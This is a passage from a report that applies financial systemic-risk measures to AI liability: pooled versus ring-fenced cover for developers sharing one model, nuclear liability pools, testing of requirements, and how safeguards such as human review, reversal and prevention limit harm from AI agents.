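So far, each developer has held its own cover. In the scenario-dependent method of Biagini and colleagues, the regulator replaces the fixed list m with a list of payouts Y for each scenario, and the payouts must add up to the same total K every time:

**find the smallest K such that Λ(X − Y) is acceptable for some payouts Y that always add up to K**

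The version that corresponds to a pooled fund allows only payouts of zero or more. A looser version also lets the regulator take money from firms that have had a good year. Biagini and colleagues prove that if the regulator can do this without limit, the requirement depends only on the plain sum of all the firms' gains and losses. The choice between versions doesn't matter in the running example, because no developer makes a gain.

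A pooled fund of 70 units is enough for A, B and C. It pays in full whenever one developer fails alone, but leaves 30 units unpaid after a fault in the shared model.

| Event (1% each) | Unpaid with 82 units of ring-fenced cover | Unpaid with a pooled fund of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the shared model | 18 | 30 |
| A fails alone | 6 | 0 |
| B fails alone | 6 | 0 |
| C fails alone | 6 | 0 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 3% | 10 | 10 |

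Ring-fencing accounts for the difference of 12 units. When A fails alone, B and C hold 28 units that can't be used to compensate A's victims, whereas every unit in a pooled fund is available. If the regulator ring-fenced only 70 units, the best allocation would be 50 for A, 20 for B and nothing for C, with an expected shortfall of 16.7.

Pooling gives no such advantage when the shared model fails, because each developer then uses up its ring-fenced cover anyway. The saving comes from the years in which only one developer fails. The pooled fund has a smaller shortfall in those years, so it can have a larger one in a shared fault and still have the same expected shortfall as separate cover. People harmed by a shared fault would therefore be worse off under the cheaper arrangement, although the two are equal on the regulator's measure.

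Fixing requirements in advance can add less than the 17% it adds in the running example. In a two-bank example with expected shortfall over the worst 5% of cases, Ararat and Feinstein found that fixed requirements cost about 5% more than a fund that the regulator distributes afterwards.

The fund is still larger than the 53.3 units from aggregating first, which gave credit for money left over in milder years. In a simulation by Feinstein and colleagues, allocating first also required more capital than aggregating first when only losses counted, because a firm's spare capital did not help the others. With an exponential penalty, allocating first required less, except where a firm had very little capital. Capital allocated first reduces each firm's loss before the penalty magnifies it, so a unit does more good there than it would after aggregation.

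With a pooled total, the regulator still has to decide how to pay claims after a shared fault, when the fund has 70 units for 100 units of harm, and how much each developer should contribute. Biagini and colleagues suggest ranking firms by their expected payout. If the fund pays 70% of every claim after a shared fault, the expected payouts of A, B and C are in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, and contributions in the same ratio would be 42, 21 and 7. C would then pay more than the 4 units it needs under ring-fencing, and might reasonably object to joining. Reducing the ring-fenced figures in proportion gives about 46.1, 20.5 and 3.4, which leaves every developer better off.

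### Nuclear liability in the United States

American nuclear power plants use both kinds of cover. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 requires each large power plant site to carry its own liability insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission raised the required amount from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024. This insurance works like ring-fenced cover, since one site's policy doesn't pay for an accident at another.

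Congress added a second layer in 1975. If an accident causes more damage than the first layer covers, the owners of all large reactors must contribute, whoever was at fault. The Commission last adjusted the maximum contribution for inflation in 2023, to about $158 million per reactor for each accident. With roughly 95 reactors in the scheme, that comes to about $15 billion. A possible 5% surcharge would bring the total for both layers to a little over $16 billion. If damage exceeded that, the industry's liability would end and Congress would have to decide on further compensation.

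The second layer is a *retrospective pool*, whose members pay only after an accident. That spares them from tying up $15 billion for an event that may never happen, but collecting the full amount would take over six years, because an owner need not pay more than about $24.7 million per reactor in any year. No accident has yet required the pool. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million, well within the first layer.

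The contributions are also much simpler than those in the financial models. The maximum is the same for each large reactor, whatever its safety record or the number of people living nearby. Reactors below 100 megawatts don't contribute to the pool, much as the regulator in the running example could excuse C.

The same structure would work for A, B and C if the money were set aside in advance. With a first layer of 10 units each and a pool of 45, the total would be 75, which is between the 70 for a full pool and the 82 for full ring-fencing. A shared fault would leave 25 units unpaid and a failure of A alone would leave 5, so the expected shortfall would be 10.

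A retrospective pool would be riskier. Suppose each developer promises to pay up to 15 units after an event, instead of contributing in advance. B and C can keep their promises when A fails alone, but all three developers face claims at once when the shared model fails. If only A could still pay, the pool would collect 15 units instead of 45, unpaid harm would rise to 55, and the expected shortfall would double to 20.

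After an accident at one nuclear plant, dozens of undamaged plants can usually keep earning money to pay their share. Developers that all depend on one model may not be able to do so if that model fails. A retrospective pool for AI would therefore need some members outside the shared failure channel, or a guarantee from someone who doesn't depend on the model.

### Computing the requirements

The calculation for three developers takes only a little algebra, but the work grows quickly as more join. To map the whole set of acceptable lists, Feinstein and colleagues lay a grid over the possible covers. They raise everyone's cover together until the system becomes acceptable, then follow the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable lists. Each test settles many points, because if a list passes, every list with more cover passes too, and if it fails, every list with less cover fails. Even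 so, with 100 possible levels of cover for each developer, there are a million possible lists for three developers and 10<sup>20</sup> for ten.

One remedy is to put firms into groups and set the same requirement for every firm in a group, which is why the simulation of 100 firms needed only two figures. This works badly if a group contains firms as different as A and C. A regulator that wants only the cheapest list can also find it by solving an optimisation problem, without computing the rest of the boundary. The problem is usually far easier to solve if the set of acceptable lists is convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable lists is also acceptable. Ararat and Feinstein show that, for their model of bank debts, a single convex optimisation also finds a Nash allocation. Other researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the requirements.

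Listing the possible outcomes is also difficult, because the number of combinations of failures doubles with each added developer, and the amount of harm may vary within each combination. Regulators would therefore have to draw random scenarios from a model and average over them. A shared fault with a 1% chance appears about 100 times in 10,000 draws, so its estimated frequency is typically off by about 10%. Halving that error requires four times as many draws.

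Ben Hammouda and Nguyen describe two existing ways to find the cheapest allocation from such samples. One draws all the scenarios at the start and then optimises. The other adjusts the covers step by step as new scenarios arrive, and has sometimes performed worse in practice. Both can be slow because they need new averages each time the covers change.

Their own method rewrites these averages with Fourier transforms, which represent a function as a combination of waves. This smooths out features such as the sharp bend where a firm's cover runs out. The method then uses points spread more evenly than random ones, and varies their number as the optimisation approaches the answer. In their experiments it was more accurate than the two sampling methods and needed less computation.

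However, the method assumes that losses vary continuously and that their joint distribution is known. The running example doesn't meet the first assumption, because each developer causes either its full harm or none. A regulator could meet it by modelling a range of possible harm for each failure, but would still have to supply its own probability of a shared fault.

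## Choosing between the two orders

Both orders of calculation need an estimate of how often developers fail together, but one order's answer depends on it much more than the other's. Holding each developer's chance of failing at 2% and varying only the sharing shows this difference.

### From no sharing to full sharing

The table sets the running example between its two rearrangements, in which the developers never fail together or always do.

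| | No sharing | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a shared fault | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Chance that a given developer fails alone | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Aggregate-then-allocate | 40 | 53.3 | 56.7 |
| Allocate-then-aggregate, pooled fund | 45 | 70 | 85 |
| Allocate-then-aggregate, ring-fenced cover | 70 | 82 | 85 |
| Cheapest ring-fenced covers for A, B and C | 50, 20, 0 | 54, 24, 4 | Any that leave 15 units uncovered |
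| Saving from pooling | 25 | 12 | 0 |

The middle column comes from the two previous sections. Without sharing, the worst 3% of cases are the 2% in which A fails and another 1% in which B fails. Total harm across these cases averages (2 × 60 + 1 × 30) / 3 = 50, so aggregate-then-allocate requires 50 − 10 = 40 units. A pooled fund of 30 or more pays in full whenever B or C fails, so only A's failures can leave harm unpaid. If each of A's failures leaves 15 units unpaid, unpaid harm averages 15 × 2 / 3 = 10 over the worst 3% of cases, which equals the tolerance, so the fund needs 60 − 15 = 45 units.

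With ring-fenced cover and no sharing, each event leaves only one developer's shortfall unpaid. The worst 3% contains the largest shortfall for 2% and the next largest for 1%, so the condition is:

**2 × (largest shortfall) + (second-largest shortfall) ≤ 30**

The smallest shortfall does not appear, so the regulator can let it grow until it equals the second smallest. The total is lowest when all three shortfalls are 10, which gives covers of 50, 20 and 0.

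Under full sharing, the shared fault makes up 2 percentage points of the worst 3%, and the remaining 1 point has no harm. Total harm across the worst 3% averages 2 × 100 / 3 = 66.7, and aggregate-then-allocate requires 56.7. Both kinds of allocate-first cover can leave at most 15 units of harm unpaid, so each requires 85.

The saving from pooling falls from 25 to 12 to 0 because pooling saves money only when some developers' cover would otherwise go unused, and a shared fault uses every developer's cover.

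Full sharing also leaves open how to split the cover between developers. Covers of 55, 25 and 5 add up to 85, and so do 45, 30 and 10, or 60, 15 and 10. The regulator therefore has to decide who pays on other grounds, such as who could have prevented the fault. The same is true once three quarters of each developer's failures are shared, because the chance of any failure at all is then no more than 3%. Every failure falls within the worst 3%, so a unit of uncovered harm uses up the same amount of tolerance at every developer.

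The stability of the aggregate-then-allocate row is misleading, because a fund of 56.7 would leave 43.3 units of harm unpaid if the shared model failed. The fund passes only because the calculation credits idle money in the 1% of the tail with no failure: (2 × 43.3 − 56.7) / 3 = 10. If the regulator counted only unpaid harm, the expected shortfall would be 28.9. The gap between this row and the pooled fund grows from 5 to 16.7 to 28.3 as sharing increases, so the credit leaves the fund most undersized where developers depend most on one supplier.

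### When the order stops mattering

Two theorems show that the order of calculation often makes no difference if money can move between firms after the event, so the order alone may not explain the gap between 56.7 and 85.

Overbeck and Schindler consider allocate-first measures with payouts that depend on the scenario. They assume that each firm has its own strictly convex loss function and that the system is acceptable if the expected sum of these losses stays below a limit. The crucial condition is that the regulator can move money from any firm to any other in any scenario. The measure then satisfies preference consistency and, under some technical conditions, the other requirements of the decomposition theorem for aggregate-first measures. The regulator can therefore rewrite the measure as an aggregation function followed by a single-firm risk measure.

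This works because a payment can always shift a loss to another firm, so only the total in each scenario matters. Overbeck and Schindler write out the result for exponential losses. If firm *i* has the loss function e<sup>α<sub>i</sub>x</sup> / α<sub>i</sub>, the requirement is:

**(1/θ) × ln E[e<sup>θ(X<sub>1</sub> + … + X<sub>n</sub>)</sup>] − c**

Here E is the average over all scenarios, 1/θ is the sum of the 1/α<sub>i</sub>, and *c* is a constant that depends on the regulator's limit. The formula uses only the sum of the firms' losses, and it reflects the regulator's separate attitude to each firm only through θ.

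Doldi, Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin (2023), in *Are Shortfall Systemic Risk Measures One Dimensional?*, prove a related result that also covers loss functions in which firms interact. They work with a joint utility function *U*, which scores the positions of all the firms together. From it they build a function of one variable:

**g(x) = the highest U that any division of a total x among the firms can achieve**

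The requirement is then the smallest amount that, added to the system's total position, makes the average of *g* at least zero. The proof assumes that *U* is increasing, differentiable, strictly concave and positive somewhere, and that at least one total has a best division. The paper also gives an explicit formula for the payouts.

The running example uses expected shortfall instead of an expected utility, but a more general remark in the same paper covers it. That remark allows any acceptance set, provided that the regulator measures cost by adding up the payouts and can divide the fixed total freely in each scenario. The harm that the pooled fund of 70 leaves unpaid is the amount by which total harm exceeds 70, so nobody needs to know which developer caused which loss.

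The pooled fund is therefore also calculated by aggregating first, and it is larger than the aggregate-then-allocate figure only because it gives no credit for idle money. So in practice, the regulator's choice is more about whether one developer's cover can pay for another's harm than about the order of the two steps.

Partial pools lie between the two orders. Doldi and colleagues show that if money can move only within certain groups, the problem reduces to one fixed amount for each group. In the half-shared case, a fund of 60 for A and B plus 10 ring-fenced for C costs 70, which achieves the full saving. Pooling B and C costs 80 (50 for A and 30 for the fund), and pooling A and C also costs 80. In this case, a regulator that cannot get every developer into one fund should pool the two largest.

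### What a formula for each developer must give up

Ring-fencing requires a separate figure for each developer, which brings back the limit on formulas that return one requirement per firm. Ararat and Feinstein (2024), in *On the Separability of Vector-Valued Risk Measures*, prove that four conditions together force such a formula to ignore all dependence between firms:

- *Monotonicity*: if losses rise anywhere, no firm's requirement falls.
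- *Convexity*: if the regulator mixes two tables of losses, no firm's requirement exceeds the corresponding average of its requirements for the two tables.
- *Lower semicontinuity*: if a series of loss tables approaches a final table, each firm's requirement for the final table is no higher than the level its requirements approach.
- *A bound from the firm's own position*: when all losses are certain, each firm's requirement stays below some limit that depends only on its own loss, however large the other firms' losses are.

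The last condition is much weaker than cash additivity, so relaxing cash additivity alone doesn't offer much of an escape.

The proof uses the standard fact that every convex, lower semicontinuous function is the upper edge of a collection of straight-line functions. If one of the lines for B's requirement gave some weight to A's losses, monotonicity would prevent that weight from being negative in any scenario. The line would then rise without limit as a certain loss for A grew. B's requirement is never below any of its lines, so it would rise too and violate the bound from B's own position. Therefore, none of the lines for B can give any weight to A's losses.

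One formula in the table does respond to dependence. B's cheapest ring-fenced cover rises from 20 without sharing to 24 with half sharing, although B still causes 30 units of harm with probability 2%. This formula must therefore break at least one of the conditions.

It breaks convexity, as three versions of the half-shared case show. B's own risk is the same in all of them.

- If A and C cause no harm, B can leave 15 units uncovered, so it needs 15 units of cover.
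- If A and C cause twice their usual harm (120 and 20), the cheapest shortfalls are still 6 each, so B needs 24.
- The average of these two tables is the running example, where B also needs 24. Convexity would allow at most (15 + 24) / 2 = 19.5.

The total requirement still benefits from diversification, even though B's own figure does not. The total is 15 in the first version and 152 in the second, for an average of 83.5, while the running example requires only 82. The lack of a diversification benefit in B's figure seems acceptable in a rule that requires more from B when it depends on the same model as its rivals. Ararat and Feinstein note that most existing allocation rules also give up either monotonicity or convexity.

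The theorem does not favour either order. B's Euler share fell from 20 to 10 when B left the shared model, so the Euler rule must also break one of the conditions. Recalculating the figures as information arrives doesn't avoid the conflict, because Ararat and Feinstein prove a version of the theorem for requirements that depend on what the regulator has learned so far. The full set of acceptable lists can satisfy comparable conditions and still reflect dependence, and the conflict arises only when the regulator picks one list from that set.

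### A test that hides the shared model

A regulator that limits only the average unpaid harm loses sight of the shared model, and penalising large losses more heavily does not solve the problem. Suppose it squares each developer's unpaid harm, adds the squares, and limits their average. With u, v and w for the shortfalls of A, B and C, the average penalty in the three cases is:

- No sharing: 2% × u² + 2% × v² + 2% × w².
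- Half shared: 1% × (u² + v² + w²) from the shared fault, plus 1% × u² + 1% × v² + 1% × w² from the separate failures.
- Fully shared: 2% × (u² + v² + w²).

All three expressions are equal. If the regulator sets the limit at 2.16, the cheapest covers are 54, 24 and 4 in every case, because 2% × (36 + 36 + 36) = 2.16. The regulator's estimate of the shared fault therefore has no effect on the requirements, even though the expected shortfall of the unpaid harm rises from 6 without sharing to 10 with half sharing and 12 with full sharing.

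Armenti and colleagues prove this in general. If the loss function is a sum of separate functions, one for each firm and each strictly convex for positive losses, the allocation with the smallest total depends only on each firm's own distribution of losses. This is because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. A steeper penalty, such as an exponential one, would not change this.

The regulator could instead square the combined unpaid harm. With the same covers, the average penalty would be 2.16 without sharing, 4.32 with half sharing and 6.48 with full sharing. But a penalty on the total alone can leave the split between firms undetermined. Armenti and colleagues consider penalties on the plain sum of all positions, in which one firm's spare capital offsets another's loss. Under such a penalty, a regulator that asks two banks for €110 million and €500 million could equally well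 ask the first for €610 million and the second for nothing. Armenti and colleagues therefore keep the separate penalties, which determine the split, and add the penalty on the total to them. Doldi and Frittelli similarly add a joint term to the sum of the firms' separate utilities.

When developers share a pool, free transfers make the requirement depend on their total harm, even if the penalties are separate. This does not extend across several pools. Overbeck and Schindler show that in their exponential example, one group's possible losses have no effect on another group's requirement. They take this as a sign that such a measure is useful only for a system with a single group. A regulator that used this kind of test with one fund for medical AI and another for financial AI would miss the risk from a model that both industries share.

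### Checking the figures against events

Once the regulator has set its requirements, it will want to know whether they were right. Two statistical properties describe how such a figure can be checked. A figure is *identifiable* if some quantity calculated from forecasts and outcomes averages zero exactly when the forecast is correct, which lets the regulator check one forecaster. A figure is *elicitable* if some scoring rule gives the correct forecast the best average score, which lets the regulator rank two forecasters.

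Value-at-risk generally has both properties. At the 3% level, the regulator can check whether losses exceed the forecast about 3% of the time. Expected shortfall alone has neither property, because it is an average over the worst cases and the forecast does not show where those cases begin. Reporting value-at-risk alongside it supplies that threshold, and the pair is elicitable.

*Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (Fissler, Hlavinová and Rudloff, 2019) extends these ideas to systems. An aggregate-first requirement is a single-firm measure applied to total harm, so the regulator can test it much as it would test a requirement for one firm. To test whether a given list of covers is just enough under an allocate-first requirement, the regulator subtracts each firm's cover from its loss, combines what remains, and applies the single-firm test to the result. The paper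 also constructs scoring rules that compare two forecasts of the whole set of acceptable lists.

Expected shortfall makes this harder because the forecaster has to report the value-at-risk of the combined unpaid harm for every possible list of covers, as well as the set of acceptable lists. To check a forecast of the cheapest list, the regulator must also confirm that the list only just meets the standard and that no other list with the same total would more than meet it. Fissler and colleagues give such a check for measures that are identifiable themselves, but leave open whether any scoring rule can rank two rival forecasts of the cheapest list. If two consultants propose different lists, the regulator may therefore have no sound way to compare their forecasts.

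A regulator usually needs less than this, because it mainly wants to know whether the covers are too low. Fissler and colleagues suggest a one-sided test that does not penalise a forecaster for asking for too much cover.

The scoring rules were also tested in a simulation with five firms and 250 observations, about the number of trading days in a year. One forecaster knew the current conditions and the other knew only the long-run distribution. The scores significantly favoured the better-informed forecaster in 94% to 100% of runs with a simple aggregation function, and in 74% to 90% with a network of debts between the firms. The scores never significantly favoured the less-informed forecaster.

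An AI regulator that relied on annual records of disasters would need 250 years to collect as many observations. A short record can also mislead. The chance of at least one failure in a year is 6% without sharing, 4% with half sharing and 2% with full sharing, so the chance of ten years without any failure is 54%, 66% and 82%. Ten years without a failure are most likely when all three developers would fail together, so such a record is weak evidence that the market has the most dangerous arrangement. The regulator will have to test the parts of its model separately, for example by comparing its predictions with the results of shutdown drills.

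### What an error in the sharing costs

The regulator's estimate of the sharing will probably be poor, so it matters how much each requirement depends on it. Let *p* be the chance of a shared fault in percentage points, and keep each developer's total chance of failing at 2%. The same steps as before give the requirements between the columns of the table:

**pooled fund = 45 + 20p when p is at most 0.75, and 100 − 30/p above that**

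**ring-fenced total = 100 − 90/(3 + 2p) when p is at most 1.5, and 85 above that**

In the earlier example, a developer had four serious incidents, two of them from a shared component. If the regulator applies that record to all three developers, it estimates that half of their failures are shared, which corresponds to a *p* of 1. If it reclassifies the cause of one incident, the estimate becomes a quarter or three quarters. The pooled fund then moves from 70 to 55 or 80, while the ring-fenced total moves only from 82 to 77.5 or 85. Across the 95% interval for the shared proportion (7% to 93%), the pooled fund ranges from about 48 to 84 and the ring-fenced total from about 73 to 85.

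Misjudging how many failures are shared also does more harm with a pool. Suppose the regulator sets its requirements assuming that half of failures are shared, but in fact all of them are. The pooled fund of 70 leaves 30 units unpaid with probability 2%, so the expected shortfall is 20, twice the tolerance. Ring-fenced cover of 82 leaves 18 units unpaid, and the expected shortfall is 12. If the regulator had assumed no sharing, the expected shortfall would be 36.7 for the pool and 20 for ring-fencing.

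A regulator that guarded against this error by raising the fund to 84 would lose nearly all the savings from pooling. The reverse mistake, assuming half sharing when there is none, costs money but does not endanger anyone. It makes the pool 25 units larger than necessary and the ring-fenced total 12 units larger.

These comparisons assume that the regulator knows how often each developer fails and is unsure only about the cause. It may instead have underestimated the chance of the shared fault. If that fault has a 2% chance on top of each developer's 1% chance of failing alone, aggregate-then-allocate requires 76.7 units, a pooled fund 85 and ring-fenced cover 87.1. The aggregate-then-allocate figure rises the most, by more than 23 units. It was stable in the table because the table held each developer's total chance of failing fixed.

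### Conditions that favour each order

Aggregate-then-allocate suits a regulator that will have a single pot of money, such as a compensation fund paid for by a levy. The fund must be able to pay any developer's victims without waiting for the developers to agree, and the regulator should count only unpaid harm when sizing it. This order is more attractive when the regulator has good evidence that many failures are separate, because pooling then saves the most. The calculation is comparatively easy because it needs only the distribution of total harm. The regulator must still choose a rule for contributions, but can change it later without recalculating the fund.

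Allocate-then-aggregate with ring-fenced cover suits a market where money cannot move between developers. They may have separate insurers or operate under different national laws, or the regulator may have no power to use one company's bond for another company's victims. Ring-fencing also makes sense when the estimate of sharing is very uncertain, because an error in it changes the total less. The regulator must apply its test to the combined unpaid harm, or the requirements will ignore the shared model.

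Contagion is another reason to allocate first, because an aggregate-first figure gives only the cost of a bail-out. Ararat and Rudloff note that the regulator cannot, in general, work out from that figure which lists of covers are acceptable. The regulator would have to repeat the aggregate-first calculation for each list it wanted to consider, with those covers already in place.

If nearly all failures come from the shared model, a properly sized pool and ring-fenced cover both need about 85 units. The regulator can then choose between them for practical reasons, such as which would pay victims faster when all three developers are in trouble at once.

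## From financial cover to safeguards: what transfers to AI

Every requirement so far has been an amount of money. A regulator of AI developers will often want safeguards instead, such as tests before release or human review of what an AI agent does. Nagaraj and Lee, whose views are their own and not the Federal Reserve's, argue that these safeguards differ enough from bank capital to require different mathematics. The numbers in their models are illustrative, so the most important conclusions are those that don't depend on them.

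### Why safeguards do not behave like capital

Capital works for banks partly because it is measured in the same unit as the losses it covers. Different kinds of AI harm often have no common unit, and Nagaraj and Lee think that choosing a conversion rate between them would only hide a value judgement in a constant. They therefore set a separate limit for each kind of harm.

Safeguards also can't replace one another. A bank can use a spare dollar against any loss, but a developer with plenty of human reviewers can't use them to restore a deleted database. Their effects don't add up either. If A installs a control that halves the harm from a failure, from 60 units to 30, a second control of the same quality halves it again, to 15, so it removes only half as much as the first. Two payments of 30 units would have covered all 60. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of a customer-service agent, a unit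 of review capacity lowers the value-at-risk by about $4,056 when there is little review and by only $589 when there is already a lot. Cash additivity, the assumption that one unit of capital cancels one unit of loss, therefore fails for safeguards.

The remaining difference is that some harm is irreversible. A later payment can make up for a financial loss, but no reserve can undo the theft of a dataset. Nagaraj and Lee regard this as the one problem that changing the formulas cannot fix, and conclude that developers must prevent such harm.

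This argument is convincing about prevention but less so about compensation. Insurers regularly pay for deaths and permanent injuries, which are as irreversible as a leaked dataset. The money doesn't undo the harm, but the victims and their families still need it. Subtracting cover from loss is still a mistake, because it treats the harm as cancelled when a developer can pay for it.

### The set of acceptable safeguards

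Nagaraj and Lee replace the amount of capital with a set of safeguard combinations. Let *m* list the level of each safeguard, such as the amount of review and the share of actions that the developer can reverse. A *mitigation function* then gives X(m), the uncertain harm that remains with those safeguards in place. The measure of risk is:

**all combinations m for which X(m) is acceptable**

In their model, harm is acceptable if the expected shortfall of each kind of harm stays within its own limit and the probability of an irreversible catastrophe stays below a separate limit.

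This closely resembles allocate-then-aggregate, which collects all the lists of covers for which Λ(X − m) is acceptable. The regulator still proposes a combination, works out what harm remains and tests it, but the mitigation function replaces the subtraction, so the test for several developers would be whether Λ(X(m)) is acceptable. As with cover, several combinations are usually acceptable, and the regulator can look for the cheapest.

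Aggregate-then-allocate transfers less well. The regulator can still add up the harm and see which developers cause most of it in the worst cases. But the next step is to find a total amount of protection and divide it among the developers, and safeguards have no unit in which to measure that total.

The shape of the set also shows which safeguards can replace each other. One of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations has two safeguards, review and the ability to reverse actions, each at a level from 0 to 3. About 53% of the combinations are acceptable, but none has a review level below about 1, even when the ability to reverse actions is at its highest. If the attacker is 1.5 times as strong, only 38% are acceptable. Financial cover had a similar limit in the running example, where A needed at least 45 units of its own whatever B and C held.

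### The floor under a shared model

When developers share a model, their own safeguards can achieve only so much. Nagaraj and Lee's earlier result, that a larger fleet averages out the agents' own harms but not a shared fault, comes with a formula for the floor that remains. If the shared fault occurs with probability *p* and causes harm *M* at each agent, and each agent's own harm averages μ, the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent approaches:

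**M × p / size of tail + μ**

The first term is the usual shortcut for expected shortfall, which applies if *p* is no larger than the tail. With numbers like A's, the formula gives the earlier figure of 20.6, of which 20 comes from the shared fault and 0.6 from each developer's own failures. This figure is an average per agent, so the total harm from a shared fault grows with the fleet.

Their simulation shows the same pattern in a different measure. A single agent needs the equivalent of $2,245 in capital against its recoverable losses. In a fleet of 256, each agent needs $153 if the agents are independent and $782 if they share a model.

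In the running example, suppose A, B and C remove all their own faults. The only event left is the fault in the shared model, with a 1% chance of 100 units of harm. The expected shortfall is 100 × 1% / 3% = 33.3, over three times the tolerance of 10. To meet the tolerance, the probability of the shared fault would have to fall from 1% to 0.3%, or the developers would have to limit the harm it causes to 30 units. They could also combine the two, for example with a probability of 0.5% and harm of 60 units.

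More generally, let *s* be the proportion of shared faults that safeguards prevent, and let *a*, *b* and *c* be the proportions of their own faults that A, B and C prevent. In any acceptable combination, failures are rare enough that all of them fall within the worst 3% of cases. The condition is then:

**100(1 − s) + 60(1 − a) + 30(1 − b) + 10(1 − c) ≤ 30**

The table assumes that all three developers prevent the same proportion of their own faults.

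| Shared faults prevented | Own faults prevented | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 63.3 |
| None | All | 33.3 |
| 70% | All | 10 |
| 80% | 90% | 10 |
| 85% | 85% | 10 |
| All | 70% | 10 |

With financial cover, the regulator could always find an acceptable list by demanding enough money from each developer. With safeguards, no combination is acceptable unless someone prevents at least 70% of the shared faults, and much of that work may be possible only for the model's supplier. Nagaraj and Lee add that developers left to themselves will spend too little on prevention when failures can spread, which matters for how the regulator divides the duties.

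They also recommend limiting how many agents depend on one model. In their formula for irreversible harm, halving the share of agents exposed to a fault has the same effect as preventing half of the harm. But the formula assumes that agents that leave the model face no comparable fault elsewhere. Suppose A, B and C have removed their own faults and move to three separate models, each with a 1% chance of a fault, and that these faults never coincide. The expected shortfall over the worst 3% of cases is (60 + 30 + 10) / 3 = 33.3, the same as before. Over the worst 1%, it falls from 100 to 60. With only three developers, separate models make the largest disaster smaller but don't reduce average harm, and a regulator that averages over the worst 3% of cases or more would see no improvement. In a fleet of hundreds of agents, faults in separate models would average out and the gain would be much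 larger.

Using separate models may also not be enough if AI agents respond to one another. If each agent adds a fraction λ of its peers' average harm to its own, the average harm is multiplied by 1/(1 − λ). Nagaraj and Lee prove that a floor can then appear even without a shared model, if agents follow each other more closely under stress. Suppose each agent causes 1 unit of harm on average, and λ is normally 0 but rises to 0.5 in a crisis that has a 1% chance of happening. Average harm doubles to 2 units in the crisis, and its expected shortfall over the worst 3% of cases is (2 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1.33, however many agents there are. To lower this floor, the regulator would have to change how agents interact.

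### Why detection and reversal can fall short

Nagaraj and Lee's strongest result concerns irreversible harm at a single agent. They divide safeguards into detection (reviewing actions and blocking harmful ones), reversal (undoing actions or limiting how far their effects reach) and prevention (making a dangerous action impossible). Suppose that irreversible events occur with probability *p* and each causes at least θ in harm. If detection and reversal do nothing to these events, the expected shortfall is at least:

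**θ × p / size of tail**

This again assumes that *p* is no larger than the tail. If the result exceeds the regulator's limit, no amount of detection or reversal can meet it, and the developer needs prevention.

In the example, θ is $50,000, *p* is about 0.59% and the tail is 1%, so the bound is about $29,700, well above the $2,500 limit. The simulated expected shortfall is even higher, at about $148,000, because most of the irreversible transfers in the simulation are larger than $50,000. The cheapest combination that meets all the limits prevents about 99% of the irreversible actions, even though prevention costs more per unit than the other safeguards. A designer can calculate the bound before building anything, but needs an estimate of *p* to do so.

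The choice of risk measure also matters. In the first simulation, enough review and reversal brings value-at-risk below the $2,500 limit, but expected shortfall stays above it at every level tested. A regulator using value-at-risk would therefore approve a system whose rare losses are very large. A limit on the probability of catastrophe per session can be misleading too. With review alone, that probability is about 0.066%, so a system that handles a million sessions a year would have about 660 irreversible events.

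The theorem assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this and say that each system's designers would have to defend the assumption. If review blocks the action with probability *q*, the bound is multiplied by 1 − *q*. In their example, review would have to block about 92% of the irreversible actions to bring the bound down to $2,500, and about 98% to bring the simulated figure down to the same amount. That is demanding but not impossible, so how far the result holds depends on how often review blocks the action.

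The paper's first simulation doesn't make this assumption. Its review blocks 90% of the harmful actions it examines, including irreversible ones, and can bring the chance of a catastrophe below the limit of 1 in 1,000 per session. The review still fails the expected-shortfall limit, so the simulation supports a weaker version of the theorem, that imperfect review may not be enough when each missed action causes very large losses.

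Whether the assumption holds depends on how the system works. Review can stop a payment that waits in a queue until a person approves it, but not one that an agent sends at once and a reviewer sees in the log an hour later. For Nagaraj and Lee, prevention includes sending irreversible actions through a separate, non-AI process with its own authorisation. The theorem's force therefore depends partly on how they classify safeguards, since a compulsory check before the action can count as prevention and a check afterwards counts as detection. In practice, regulators need to make sure the check comes before the action.

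When developers share a model, the reviewer also needs to be independent of that model's faults. Suppose A, B and C use a reviewer that stops 90% of all failures, whatever their cause. The expected shortfall falls from 63.3 to about 6.7, and the system passes without any other safeguard. If the reviewer is built on the shared model, it might stop 90% of the developers' own failures but none of the shared ones. The expected shortfall is then 36.7, and the system fails badly. Both reviewers would score 90% on a test of ordinary failures, so the regulator would also have to test them on faults in the shared model.

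### When the obligation is money

If the duty is to buy insurance, post a bond or pay into a fund, the earlier methods apply almost directly. A bond is ring-fenced cover, and a *mutual* insurer, which its policyholders own, can work as a pooled fund. Premiums and contributions need an allocation rule. In practice, though, insurers are reluctant to sell cover for many failures that happen at once.

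Suppose an insurer sells 1 unit of cover to each of 100 developers, and each developer has a 2% chance of failing in a given year. The insurer expects to pay 2 units a year. If failures are independent, holding 8 units is enough in more than 999 years out of 1,000. If half of the failures come from one shared model, expected claims are still 2 units, but the insurer needs 100 units to survive a fault that makes every developer fail at once. If investors want 10% a year on the money they set aside, annual premiums have to total about 12 units, compared with 2.8 when failures are independent.

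Leung and colleagues reach the same conclusion about insurance against the failure of a foundation model, arguing that a premium reflecting the largest possible correlated loss would exceed what customers would pay. Using public materials, they compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found no product that covers losses accumulating across many customers of one model. They also quote Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who distinguishes a very large loss at one company, which insurers may be able to absorb, from "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

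Many insurers have responded by excluding AI losses. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard generative AI exclusions, written by the insurance data company Verisk, to general liability policies. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked state regulators to allow their own exclusions, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Berkley's proposed wording would apply even to products that merely include AI, while AIG said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in August that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk more widely.

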